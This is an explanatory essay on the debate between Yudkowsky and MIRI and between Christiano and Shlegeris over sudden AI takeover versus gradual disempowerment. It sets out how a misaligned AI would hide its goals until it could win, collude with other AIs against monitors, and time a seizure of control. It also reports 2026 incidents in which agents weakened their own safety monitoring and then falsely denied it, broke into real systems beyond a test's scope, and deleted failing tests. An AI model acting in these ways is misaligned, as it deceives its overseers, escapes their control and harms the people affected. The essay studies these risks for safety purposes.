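# Why Yudkowsky and MIRI expect sudden takeover rather than gradual disempowerment

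## Two ways humanity could lose control to AI

Many researchers who study the long-term risks of artificial intelligence think that people could permanently lose control of their future to AI systems, but they disagree about how. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist, expects a sudden takeover by an AI far more capable than people, in which everyone dies. Others expect people to lose influence gradually as AI takes over the work of running companies, governments and cultural life. The two outcomes call for different defenses, because ensuring that no AI had harmful goals would prevent the sudden takeover but might not prevent the gradual loss of influence. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this gradual loss could happen even if every AI did what its designers intended.

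### The people and the main texts

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has spent two decades on the problem of giving very capable AI the right goals. MIRI now thinks the field is far from solving it. In *The Problem*, a 2025 statement of MIRI's position, the institute's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments intervene soon and aggressively.

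Yudkowsky's main opponent on the speed of AI progress is Paul Christiano, who ran OpenAI's language model alignment team before moving to the Alignment Research Center (Filan, 2021). Their dispute continues an earlier one from 2008, when Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated online whether generally intelligent AIs could improve their own abilities very quickly. Christiano's disagreement with Yudkowsky is only partial, since he gave the fast scenario about one chance in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about their dispute.

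The current debate began in February 2018, when Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that weaker AIs would transform the world before very powerful ones existed. A year later, in *What failure looks like* (2019), he described how humans might then lose control. In late 2021 MIRI published a series of chat logs between its researchers and outsiders, including a live argument between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) about *Takeoff speeds*. Yudkowsky listed his reasons for expecting catastrophe in *AGI Ruin* in June 2022, and Christiano replied the same month with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. Kulveit and colleagues published their paper in January 2025. Later that year Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares made their case to general readers in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

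### The terms of the dispute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work. A superintelligence is far better than humans at every mental task, including science, business and war. An AI is misaligned if its goals conflict with what its makers or people in general want.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In a fast takeoff, this happens so quickly that superintelligence exists before the world has changed much. People who expect one usually do so because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which builds better AI still. In a slow takeoff, weaker AIs transform the world first. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3% growth a year, output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling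 in four years requires about 19% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would be a greater economic upheaval than any in history.

A gradual transition might also be short. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023) reports that the researcher Tom Davidson expected AI to go from doing 20% of human jobs, weighted by their economic value, to doing all of them in about three years. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. The post compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which has no sudden steps but is too steep for anyone to want to ski down.

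A sudden takeover is an abrupt, deliberate and irreversible seizure of control by one AI or by several acting together. The definition includes several AIs because many might exist by then. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky expects that twenty superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with one another and not with humanity, so their rivalry would not protect humans. To succeed, the AI or AIs would need enough power to overcome all opposition in the world, which the literature calls a decisive strategic advantage.

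Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step, eventually irreversible loss of human influence as AI replaces people, without any coordinated seizure of power. Kulveit and colleagues use "disempowered" to mean "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes." Disempowered people might be comfortable or even rich for a while, but they might also starve if AI-run industries outbid them for land and energy. Gradual disempowerment and sudden takeover can therefore both end in extinction, though by different routes.

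### Why an AI might seek control

A deliberate seizure requires an AI that pursues control, and Yudkowsky's argument for expecting such an AI assumes two general claims. Orthogonality is the claim that a capable mind can have almost any goal. Intelligence helps an AI find ways to achieve its goals, but does not by itself make those goals kind. Instrumental convergence is the claim that most goals give an AI a reason to seek power, because it will usually achieve more of what it wants if it has more resources, and less if somebody shuts it down or rewrites its goals. The stock example is an AI that tries to make as many paperclips as possible. It could have reason to kill people without hating them, because they are made of atoms that could become paperclips and they might switch it off.

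MIRI defines an AI's goals by behavior alone. A system has a goal if it persistently pushes the world toward some outcome and adapts when something gets in the way, so the argument does not require an AI to have human desires. The chess program Stockfish has a goal in this sense, because it plays to win whatever its opponent does and changes its plans whenever a move blocks them.

These claims imply that a misaligned AI would have a reason to take power, but not that it would be able to. They also don't show that AIs will be misaligned. Yudkowsky argues for that separately, based on the weakness of current training methods.

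### Speed, abruptness and intent

Sudden takeover is by definition both abrupt and intended, while gradual disempowerment is neither. How fast AI improves is a separate question from how abruptly humans lose control and whether any AI intends that loss. Either fast or slow progress is consistent with an abrupt or a gradual loss of control, so someone who expects steady progress need not expect a gradual decline.

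| | Humans lose control abruptly | Humans lose control by degrees |
|---|---|---|
| AI ability grows fast | An AI improves itself to superintelligence while the outside world looks ordinary, then kills everyone at once. This is close to what Yudkowsky expects. | Superhuman but obedient AI arrives within months. Over the next decades governments and firms hand it one decision after another, until people cannot take them back. |
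| AI ability grows slowly | AIs run companies, police forces and armies well for years, then stop obeying once people could no longer recover. Christiano described this in 2019. | Each year AI does more of the work for which employers and states used to need people, and people's leverage shrinks with it. This is the case Kulveit and colleagues make. |

The combination of fast growth in AI ability and gradual loss of human control has the fewest advocates, but it is logically possible. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition pushes firms and states to replace people with AI. That pressure would exist whether the AI had arrived over decades or over a summer. They say their scenario does not require jumps in ability, but they do not say that a jump would prevent it.

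Whether an AI intends the loss of control is also separate from how quickly it happens. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano allows for "bloodless revolutions," in which AIs that seek influence gain it legally or by manipulation, without an open break. That would be a gradual loss that some AI intended. He also imagines military leaders giving an order one day and finding that nobody and nothing carries it out. They would discover the loss suddenly, although it had been building for years.

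The answers can be combined freely, but some combinations are more likely than others, depending on the speed of takeoff. A gradual loss of control through the economy and the state takes time, because institutions have to adopt AI widely first, and a fast enough takeoff would not leave time for that. Christiano acknowledges that the faster the takeoff, the closer his own expectations come to the familiar picture of one AI that surprises its creators and overpowers everyone.

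### Slow progress and sudden loss

People most often miss the combination in which AI improves slowly and humans still lose control in a day. Christiano explained in a 2019 essay how this could happen. Developers train an AI by trying out many patterns of behavior and keeping those that score well. If one of these patterns seeks influence for its own sake, it will score well too, because an AI gains influence by doing good work. If developers then give more responsibility to the AIs that seem trustworthy, seeming trustworthy just becomes the best way for an AI to gain power.

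For years such AIs would be useful, earning money for their owners and giving sensible advice. Now and then one would fail badly, perhaps an automated company that took its customers' money and vanished, and people would fix the fault. If people were good at catching small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one. Society would come to depend on automated systems so heavily that it could not recover if many failed together. From that point the AIs would have less to gain from good behavior. Christiano expects such a collapse to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when society would first be unable to recover from it.

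Steady growth in an AI's abilities can produce a sudden change in its conduct. Suppose an AI's only goal is to gain control, and it would have a 60% chance of success if it acted today. A year of good behavior would raise this to 99%, with a 5% risk that its developers replace it in the meantime. Waiting gives it a chance of 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94%, so it waits. A year later, further delay could add at most one percentage point and would carry the same 5% risk, so it acts at once, even though its abilities never jumped.

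This is a threshold effect, in which a small, smooth change in an underlying quantity causes a large change in results. Yudkowsky gave his own version in the 2021 debate. An AI that can hide 95% of what its actions mean from its operators does nothing suspicious, because they would catch it, but once it can hide everything, it strikes. It might get from the first level to the second in hours. Yudkowsky was defending a fast takeoff, but the reasoning works just as well if that improvement takes ten years.

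If the risk of replacement were 50% instead of 5%, however, waiting would give the AI in the example only about a 50% chance of success, so it would do better to act today at 60%. It would then fail four times in ten, and a failure would warn people. Companies that often retire their models might therefore see clumsy early attempts, provided a model did not expect its successor to share its goals. Christiano also says he does not know how often training would produce influence-seeking AIs, though he finds it very plausible that it would do so by default.

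Yudkowsky's idea of the first critical try gets its force from AIs waiting to act until they can win. The first critical try is the first time anyone runs an AI able to kill or permanently overpower everyone, when nobody can correct a failure. Engineers usually learn from mistakes, but all their earlier experience would come from AIs that could not yet win and so had good reason to behave. In his 2022 reply, Christiano accepts that the critical try has to succeed, but he thinks researchers can learn a great deal from experiments before it.

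In the same reply, he also gives "a good chance" to an abrupt catastrophe that looks like a coup, with little opportunity to resist, and says that people keep reducing this risk to duller stories. He thinks AI will probably take years, not decades, to go from having a large impact to making the world unrecognizable, and that months are a real possibility. Evidence that AI is improving steadily is therefore not enough to show that people would lose control gradually.

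The waiting story also makes it hard to date the loss of control. By the time the AIs stop obeying, people can no longer recover, and they may have passed that point without noticing. One could call this a sudden takeover, since the AIs chose the moment and acted together, but one could also say that a long slide made it possible. The takeover is what ended human control if people could still have reversed their dependence just before an AI became able to win. Otherwise, the slide had already ended it, and a later coup would only make the loss visible.

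Yudkowsky thus differs from Kulveit and colleagues mainly over whether an AI both able and willing to take over will arrive before human influence declines past the point where people can reverse it. Whichever happened first, the other would then make little difference to the outcome.

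## Why Yudkowsky expects a single decisive blow

Yudkowsky gives his reasons most fully in *AGI Ruin*, which MIRI hosts on its website. It lists about forty numbered points, most of them about why AI would end up with the wrong goals. Eight of them explain why such an AI would win in one blow. Yudkowsky does not arrange these as a formal argument, but they amount to four premises:

1. AI will far exceed human ability, and it could gain power that does not depend on human infrastructure (items 1 and 2).
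2. A misaligned AI will behave well until it expects to win (items 13, 14 and 31).
3. Other AIs will not hold it back, because they will side with one another against humans (items 34 and 35).
4. Developers must get the goals of the first dangerous AI right, because nobody will survive to correct a mistake (item 3).

If all four premises hold, the takeover comes without warning, no rival stops it and nobody recovers from it. Yudkowsky also predicts sharp gains in AI ability (item 15), but none of the premises strictly depends on them. Christiano answered each premise in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*.

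### Overwhelming ability

Yudkowsky's evidence that AI will not stop at the human level comes from the board game Go. After about a day of playing against itself, the program AlphaZero surpassed everything people had learned about Go, without studying any human games. Go has exact rules and allows millions of practice games. Neither is true of conquering a country, so the example shows only that human knowledge need not limit what an AI can learn.

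MIRI says a superintelligence could do at least as much as a small nation of brilliant scientists who never rest and think ten thousand times faster than people. They would do about two centuries of thinking each week. MIRI concedes that their experiments would not speed up as much, but expects them to plan and simulate more, and to prefer very small machines that they could test quickly.

Yudkowsky then claims that a capable enough AI with even a modest channel to the outside world could build up power that doesn't depend on human infrastructure. His usual illustration is an AI that has self-replicating molecular machines built and uses them to kill everyone at the same moment. Independence matters because an AI that still needed people to run power stations and chip factories would have a reason to keep them alive, at least until robots could replace them.

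Christiano agrees that people would have very little chance of keeping control if extremely powerful misaligned AIs were running on a server farm somewhere. But he argues that slightly weaker AIs would exist first, and that they would either have killed people "in more boring ways" or have greatly advanced human research (disagreement 2). Yudkowsky's picture of one extraordinary AI in an otherwise ordinary world would therefore never occur.

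Death by more ordinary means would be no better, and it could still come suddenly. Only the advance in human research could prevent this, and Yudkowsky had already argued against relying on it (items 5 to 7), because a weak, safe AI would not stop another developer from building a dangerous one six months later, and an AI strong enough to stop every other developer would itself be dangerous. Christiano replies that no single act has to stop every other developer. He says well-aligned AIs could speed up safety research, demonstrate the danger convincingly, and use up opportunities that a hostile AI would need to grow.

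Christiano also thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how hard it would be to take over the world covertly and how strongly governments would respond (disagreement 6). He was writing about an AI company that used its AI to impose its will on the world, so the point applies only partly to an AI acting alone. Such an AI has no employees who might talk to the press, but it has to deceive its own developer. MIRI answers that a superintelligence could prepare many attempts at once and would need only one to succeed. That helps the AI as long as the preparations stay secret, since a single discovery could alert the governments Christiano expects to respond.

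### Concealment

Yudkowsky concludes that developers cannot learn an AI's goals by watching its behavior, because a misaligned AI would have reason to wait until it could win. An AI that understands its situation can act in ways that mislead them. He doubts that tests would help, since an AI first seriously considers killing and replacing its operators when it expects to succeed, and a staged version of that choice is a different situation. MIRI compares such tests to giving power in a board game to someone who knows you are watching, to learn whether they would abuse real power.

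In item 13, Yudkowsky roughly estimates that if deceiving the developers is a typical problem of superintelligence, appearing neither especially early nor especially late, then about half of all the problems will first appear in AIs that can already deceive. Christiano finds this misleading. He argues that researchers can study deception in advance and move on to the later problems once they solve it, and that if they fail to solve it, everyone dies whatever the later problems are. His reply assumes that researchers will still have time to study the later problems after solving deception.

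Christiano's main objection is that training would change an AI that avoided major technical work, or hid how able it was, while it waited (disagreement 3). Developers train an AI by repeatedly adjusting it toward whatever behavior scores better, and impressive work scores well, so an AI that held back would get lower scores. Christiano therefore expects that before any AI can design molecular machines, earlier AIs will have openly done things almost as impressive.

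This is a good objection to the idea that an AI could hide its abilities, but not to the idea that it could hide its goals. As in Christiano's own 2019 story, an AI with hidden goals can score as well as a trustworthy one, so training doesn't select against it. Developers would then know roughly how capable their AI was, but not what it would do with its abilities.

Training might also miss some hidden abilities, because it acts only on the tasks that developers train for. An AI could do excellent research and still deliberately fail a test of whether it can break into computers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the danger from the AI company's own models, treats hidden abilities and hidden misalignment separately. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment that affects their behavior in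 general. One limitation it lists is that hidden abilities may be stronger than it believes.

MIRI cites the 2024 Sleeper Agents experiment as an early sign of concealment. Anthropic researchers gave a model secret instructions during training, and the model hid them when evaluated and reasoned, rather incompetently, about when to lie. MIRI worries that observers conclude from this incompetence that the behavior is harmless. But the experiment also supports Christiano, because it shows that researchers can produce deception on purpose and study it in an AI too weak to do much harm.

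### Cooperation among AIs

Yudkowsky thinks that having many AIs check one another's work would stop protecting people once the AIs could read one another's code and predict from it what the others would do, because they could then make binding deals. In his example, an AI that secretly wants paperclips checks designs made by another that secretly wants staples. The designer commits to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets a dangerous design through. The checker can verify this commitment, so it approves the design. People could not join such deals, because they cannot read a superintelligence's code well enough to know whether it will keep its word.

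Christiano replies that the early systems will be too messy for this. Other AIs would have to judge them by their behavior, using much the same methods as people do. He also argues that oversight doesn't have to depend on what the AIs want, because developers can train an AI until it raises convincing objections to other AIs' proposals. Yudkowsky is right only if the AIs are inclined to cooperate with each other and this kind of training fails.

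Messy code rules out only one way for AIs to cooperate. People organize coups without reading one another's minds, and Christiano himself thinks an abrupt AI coup is likely enough to worry about. Copies of a single model might also share a goal and so have nothing to bargain over. But for AIs with different goals, Yudkowsky's premise is much more plausible if they are mature superintelligences than if they are the first AIs that could do serious harm.

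### The first critical try

Yudkowsky says that most of the danger comes from having to succeed on the first critical try. He thinks people would learn to align AI within a hundred years if they had unlimited retries. He would accept a powerful AGI that had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but he thinks developers are not on course to achieve even that.

Under item 3, an AI also counts as dangerous if it can manipulate people as if they were machinery, or break into other computers and build a smarter AI on them, even if it can't invent a weapon. Because any of several abilities would be enough, developers might not know which version of their AI was the first dangerous one.

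Christiano argues that Yudkowsky conflates two claims, that the first critical try at alignment has to succeed and that nobody can learn anything about alignment before it (disagreement 1). He accepts only the first claim. Researchers have small-scale models of alignment failures, and they have standards they cannot yet meet for understanding the inside of an AI. They can make progress on both by trial and error, but companies can build valuable products without solving these problems, so they are not forced to solve them. Christiano concludes that having to succeed on the first critical try makes alignment vastly harder for institutions but not much harder scientifically.

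His complaint is a little unfair, since Yudkowsky grants in item 3 that people can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems. They disagree instead about how much of that information will still hold for stronger ones.

### The dragon exchange

Yudkowsky returned to this question in August 2025, in the comments under MIRI's *The Problem*. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AIs safely even if they are untrustworthy, had objected that MIRI wrote as if superintelligence would arrive suddenly. He argued that if AIs of roughly human ability existed for several years first, people could study them and use them for safety work. He still puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 35%.

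Yudkowsky answered with what the LessWrong post *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* calls his "Dragon story". A city raises a baby dragon that will one day be strong enough to burn it down. Its keepers will have to apply what they learn from the baby correctly to the adult on the first try. It does not help if the dragon matures in a decade instead of a day, or if there are a hundred dragons with different owners, because at some point the dragons still become able to destroy the city.

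Shlegeris agreed that no plan removes all the risk from that step. But Yudkowsky was making the much stronger claim that the lessons would probably fail to carry over. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, despite the differences between the two places. Shlegeris argued that to show that safety methods will fail, one has to say which differences between the safe and the dangerous situations matter, and why.

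Shlegeris pointed out that AIs might start wanting to overpower people well before or well after they become able to. If the wish came much later, people would have highly capable AIs that were not hostile and could help with safety. If it came much earlier, researchers could observe weak AIs plotting and test which remedies worked. The danger is greatest if the wish and the ability arrive close together, and he saw no strong argument that they would.

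He also conceded that if AIs are already working against their developers, whether the developers notice a problem depends closely on whether the AIs could succeed. The developers could then learn very little from good behavior beforehand. His answer to the dragon story is therefore convincing only if weak AIs plot clumsily or not at all, rather than hiding their plotting well.

Yudkowsky replied with a rough calculation in which two dozen things change between the safe and the dangerous situations. Twelve show up early, researchers foresee and test for six more, and the last six are surprises. If one third of the researchers' solutions then fail, everyone dies. These changes included AIs becoming smarter than all of humanity, being built by earlier AIs, and having options they never had in training.

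Another commenter objected that safeguards can back one another up. Suppose there are three, and each has an independent two-thirds chance of still working. The chance of success is about 30% if safety requires all three, but about 96% if any one is enough, as when each of three monitors can trigger a shutdown. However, an AI trying to get past the monitors would look for a weakness they had in common, so their failures might not be independent.

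*Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, a dialogue written in response to Yudkowsky's argument, raises the related problem that anyone can make success look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. If each of 24 independent steps has a 95% chance of success, the chance that all succeed is only 29%, and raising that to 90% would require about 99.6% at each step. Image generators exist because getting hands, birds and color combinations right are not independent problems. The same reasoning would treat them as separate steps and conclude that nobody could have built an AI that makes pictures people enjoy.

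A commenter on the dialogue suggested looking at developers' track records instead. Preventing problems while the stakes are low earns a team some trust, but a team that fixes problems only after they appear will probably not prevent the next one.

Yudkowsky had also cited this kind of evidence, noting that Anthropic's Sonnet model was deleting tests that its code failed instead of fixing the code, and asking where the worldwide halt was. Shlegeris replied that many people, including Yudkowsky, had predicted such cheating for years, so it was a poor example of a surprise caused by greater ability. He said he would start to expect continual surprises if every tenfold increase in effective computing power brought strange new failures that researchers could not find in weaker models even when they looked.

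### Warning signs in 2026

AI agents, which carry out long tasks on computers by themselves, produced many more failures in 2026. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June one agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not hear of it until September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

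In October OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. The company said this could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

Other companies' models misbehaved too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations.

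Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more cases, in which Claude models broke into real systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, so these cases are weak evidence of hostile intent, but they show how easily developers can miss a failure. Anthropic didn't find one January incident until August, after its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had left out the relevant ones.

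The most direct evidence on the first critical try comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief, relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not cover other companies' models.

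METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Yudkowsky can claim this review as support, since if the risk is low because the models are weak, that is reassuring only while they stay weak. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also writing for METR, found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI needs for AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

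Christiano and Shlegeris can point out that people observed all these failures and survived them. The agents overstepped while developers could still investigate, instead of waiting until they could win, and this gave researchers real cases to study. The companies also reacted. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training to improve safety, though this is far from the worldwide halt Yudkowsky had asked about. She adds that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether AIs might try to seize control, and that training may simply have taught models to do well on alignment tests.

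The incidents are poor evidence about whether AIs are patiently concealing their goals, because an AI that hid its goals well would not cause any. Clumsy misbehavior shows that some agents do not hide everything, but it does not rule out that some are hiding something.

By Shlegeris's standard, the 2026 cases do not yet support Yudkowsky, since most of them seem to be more serious versions of overreach researchers already knew about. Developers' track records support him more, because OpenAI and Anthropic were responding to failures that had already happened. A better test would be whether the remedies for these failures still work on much more capable models, although even that would not reveal an AI that was only pretending to have improved.

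## Whether AI ability will jump or climb steadily

The faster AI passes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, the less time people would have to test safety remedies on stronger models. Christiano's 2018 test measures this speed by whether world output doubles over four years (about 19% growth a year) before it first doubles in one. AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI, also quotes a longer version, in which output doubles over eight years (about 9% a year) before it first doubles in two (about 41% a year).

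Yudkowsky, by contrast, said in a debate about the test that he mainly expected economic growth to stay near 5% a year until everybody died within seconds of each other (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021).

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that Christiano's test can mislead, because AI might improve steadily but not affect output until very late. Suppose AI produces 1% of world output and quadruples its contribution every year, while the rest of output stays constant. Total output goes from 100 to 103, 115, 163 and then 355. It more than doubles in the last year without having doubled over any earlier four-year period. This takeoff would count as fast under Christiano's test, although AI's contribution grew at the same rate throughout.

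### Competition and the slightly worse AI

Christiano expects a climb mainly because of competition. When he and Yudkowsky returned to the subject in November 2021, he gave two rules of thumb: giant jumps are rare in a field where many people are making slow, steady progress, and a field worth a lot of money usually attracts many people. AI that could transform the world would be worth an enormous amount, so he expects huge investment in anything close to it. He said that a big AI application would seriously challenge his view if it came from a clever insight in a field where few people worked.

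His 2018 essay makes a similar argument about investors. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI able to take over the world, someone could almost certainly have raised half as much six months earlier to train one that would transform the world, and made huge profits for those six months. Yudkowsky replied that an AI built on 19 of the 20 necessary ideas need not have 95% of the effect, or even 10%. For example, nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used most of the same ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

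Even a steady climb could be very fast at the end. In a simplified model that Christiano described, AI's output doubles every year while humans drive the research, then in six months once AI takes that over, then in three, and so on. If the pattern continued, all the doublings after the handover would fit into a single year. This differs from Yudkowsky's picture in that several years of increasingly useful AI come first.

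The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra helped Christiano and Yudkowsky find where they disagreed. The three discussed how long an AI would need to improve itself to superintelligence without human help. All three accepted that an AI able to do this in two years would exist before one that needed only two hours. Christiano guessed that the time needed might halve each year. At that rate, the drop from two years to two hours would take about 13 years, so the slower AI would have finished long before anyone could build the faster one.

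Yudkowsky doubted that the curve was so regular. He thought some AIs would never succeed, however long they ran. Cotra suggested that Yudkowsky expected the time needed to fall from infinity directly to a short time, while Christiano expected it to fall first to a long time and then shrink. Christiano agreed that this was probably his main disagreement with Yudkowsky.

### Precedents for a jump

Yudkowsky's favorite precedents are inventions that achieved little until they worked. At the University of Chicago, a nuclear pile was almost good enough to sustain a chain reaction only an hour before one first did. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but none that flew at a fifth of its speed.

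Christiano answered that the Flyer had to become much better before it mattered, and that by the time it did, aviation was an ordinary industry. He considered the atomic bomb the most extreme case, but even the bomb took years and tens of billions of dollars, in a country responsible for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions. He expected AI to develop like computers, cars, solar panels and almost everything else. His argument is strong for economic effects but weaker for takeover, because an AI does not need customers to seize power.

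Yudkowsky puts more weight on the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery, yet they have had far less than 10% of humanity's effect on the world. Evolution selected human abilities for chipping stone axes and outwitting rivals, but those abilities were general enough to let people build nuclear plants.

Christiano replied that developers try to make AI useful, whereas evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness. He therefore expected developers to find the valuable parts of general intelligence earlier and improve them gradually. Yudkowsky accepted that AI ability might follow a different curve. But he argued that human evolution is still evidence about what designs are possible, since a fairly small change to an ape's brain produced abilities in many new fields at once.

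They also disagreed about what the change was. Christiano thought it was mostly brain size. Yudkowsky asked why large dinosaurs, which could have supported big brains more easily, had not become intelligent, and concluded that evolution first had to find better algorithms. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from the online companion to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares note that human brains are three or four times larger than chimpanzees' and suggest that a similar increase might or might not be enough for a comparable leap in AI. OpenAI's GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2, which suggests that size alone does not always produce such a leap.

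The game of Go offers better data. According to MIRI, within a year Go programs went from never beating even the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. Christiano compared this with the trend from 1980 to 2015, when programs gained about one "stone", a unit of playing strength, each year. He thought AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, was roughly on trend, but its successor AlphaZero was well ahead. During the conversation he raised his estimate of AlphaZero's lead over the trend from about five years to about ten.

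That was a real concession, but he explained that few people had invested much in Go before DeepMind did, so his rule about crowded fields did not apply. The example therefore supports Yudkowsky's view only if the last steps toward superintelligence also come from a neglected line of research. Yudkowsky thought they might, since a prototype can be far ahead of anything on sale.

Yudkowsky also complained that people can always find a smooth curve after the event. When Christiano used a graph that measured Go ability in stones, Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had searched for a measure that made the result look predictable. Christiano replied that the graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. Yudkowsky's complaint is still fair as a general warning, because a forecast of smooth progress is of little use unless the forecaster names the measure in advance.

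### Regulation and the economy

Even if weaker AIs came first, Yudkowsky did not expect them to transform the economy, because laws and institutions would get in the way. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves almost no time if approval takes months. A car that can handle 99% of road situations is nearly useless unless someone builds a city for it. He thought strange, half-brilliant AIs might exist for a few months or years, but that nobody would let them build houses.

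Cotra and Christiano replied that housing and medicine were the wrong places to look for explosive growth. It could begin in software, chip design, manufacturing and shipping, where regulators interfere less and AI companies are eager customers. Yudkowsky partly accepted this. If AI helped quadruple the production of computing hardware from 2.5% of world output, total output might rise by only about a tenth, but he said the increase in hardware production would look much more like part of an explosion in AI ability.

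This weakens the four-year doubling as a test of either view. AI could speed up its own development enormously through a small part of the economy while most people noticed little change in their lives.

### How threshold effects work

A nuclear pile shows how a small change can have an enormous effect. Its multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation. If the factor is 0.99, about 0.004% of the original number remains after 1,000 generations. If it is 1.01, there are about 21,000 times as many as at the start. The two results differ by a factor of about 500 million, though the neutrons behave the same way in both cases.

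Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of the nuclear pile to argue that smooth progress can still have drastic results. METR has found that the length of the tasks AIs can complete has grown roughly exponentially, but this trend doesn't show whether a threshold lies ahead. Nobody knows what took humans past their own threshold, so nobody can say how close AI is to a similar one.

However, a threshold explains why growth starts but not why it is fast. At a factor of 1.01, the number of neutrons doubles about every 70 generations. A neutron generation lasts a tiny fraction of a second, but if each generation were a new AI model that took a month to make, one doubling would take nearly six years. Growth is also slowest just above the threshold, so people would get some warning if the factor rose gradually. AI ability could leap within days only if the factor went well past 1 or each generation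 were very short.

### AI that improves AI

Yudkowsky thinks AI could meet both conditions. An AI might be able to read its own source code, copy itself and test changes on the copies, none of which humans can do. Its developers could also make it 100 times larger by adding processors, and it might run some thoughts 10,000 times faster than a person. Christiano had written that AI mediocre at self-improvement would come before AI that was great at it. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought the gap might be a month or even an hour.

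Yudkowsky has illustrated how an AI could have a close predecessor that had little effect on the world. In his example, which he offered as one possibility, a company uses an AI to help with ordinary experiments, then applies a better version to the AI itself. The result is promising, so the company gives it ten times the computing power. The next system is general enough to realize that it should hide its abilities, and it secretly builds a successor elsewhere on the internet.

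Item 15 of *AGI Ruin* argues that a sharp gain in ability might break many of the properties that had kept an AI safe, at about the same time. Its example is human evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants. For tens of thousands of years, human desires served that end well enough. Then technology advanced in a burst, and people used contraception to satisfy those desires without having children.

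In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano disputes each step of this argument. He expects AI to improve itself by doing research much as people do and to get better at it gradually, so he doesn't think being "smart enough to improve itself" is a crucial threshold (disagreement 4). He argues that developers can keep training AIs as they become more intelligent, and never have to keep them safe through one drastic change (disagreement 9). He considers Yudkowsky's confidence in sharp gains unjustified, and finds the claims about hard thresholds even less plausible (disagreement 10).

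Christiano also argues that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it should be able to greatly speed up safety research (disagreement 7). Self-improvement would then leave less time, but more safety work would get done in it. This is a good reply to the claim that acceleration alone dooms people, but it does not show that safety research would finish first. If safety needs ten years of work at today's pace and dangerous AI needs five, doubling both speeds means safety takes five years and dangerous AI takes two and a half, so safety still arrives too late. Christiano acknowledges that AI help does not make the problem go away. For safety to finish first in such a case, AI would have to speed up safety work more than other research, or people would have to slow the other research down.

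*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* describes a possible mixed outcome, in which AI improves gradually and predictably, then jumps to superintelligence. The jump could happen because developers might find it hard to stop at an AI that can do research alone but is not yet much more capable than people. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* predicts that AGI skilled in science and engineering would probably far outperform humans "immediately (or very quickly)."

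The forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* is much less certain. It gives a 25% chance that less than two years will pass between AGI and an AI that can make a century of technological progress in one year, a 50% chance of less than ten years, and a 75% chance of less than fifty.

### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano found it surprisingly hard to choose a bet that would be settled before the end of the world. In November 2021 they settled on whether an AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school students, in any year from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to be built before the contest. Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, which puts his estimate at 8% and Yudkowsky's at 16% or more. Christiano gave only a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem.

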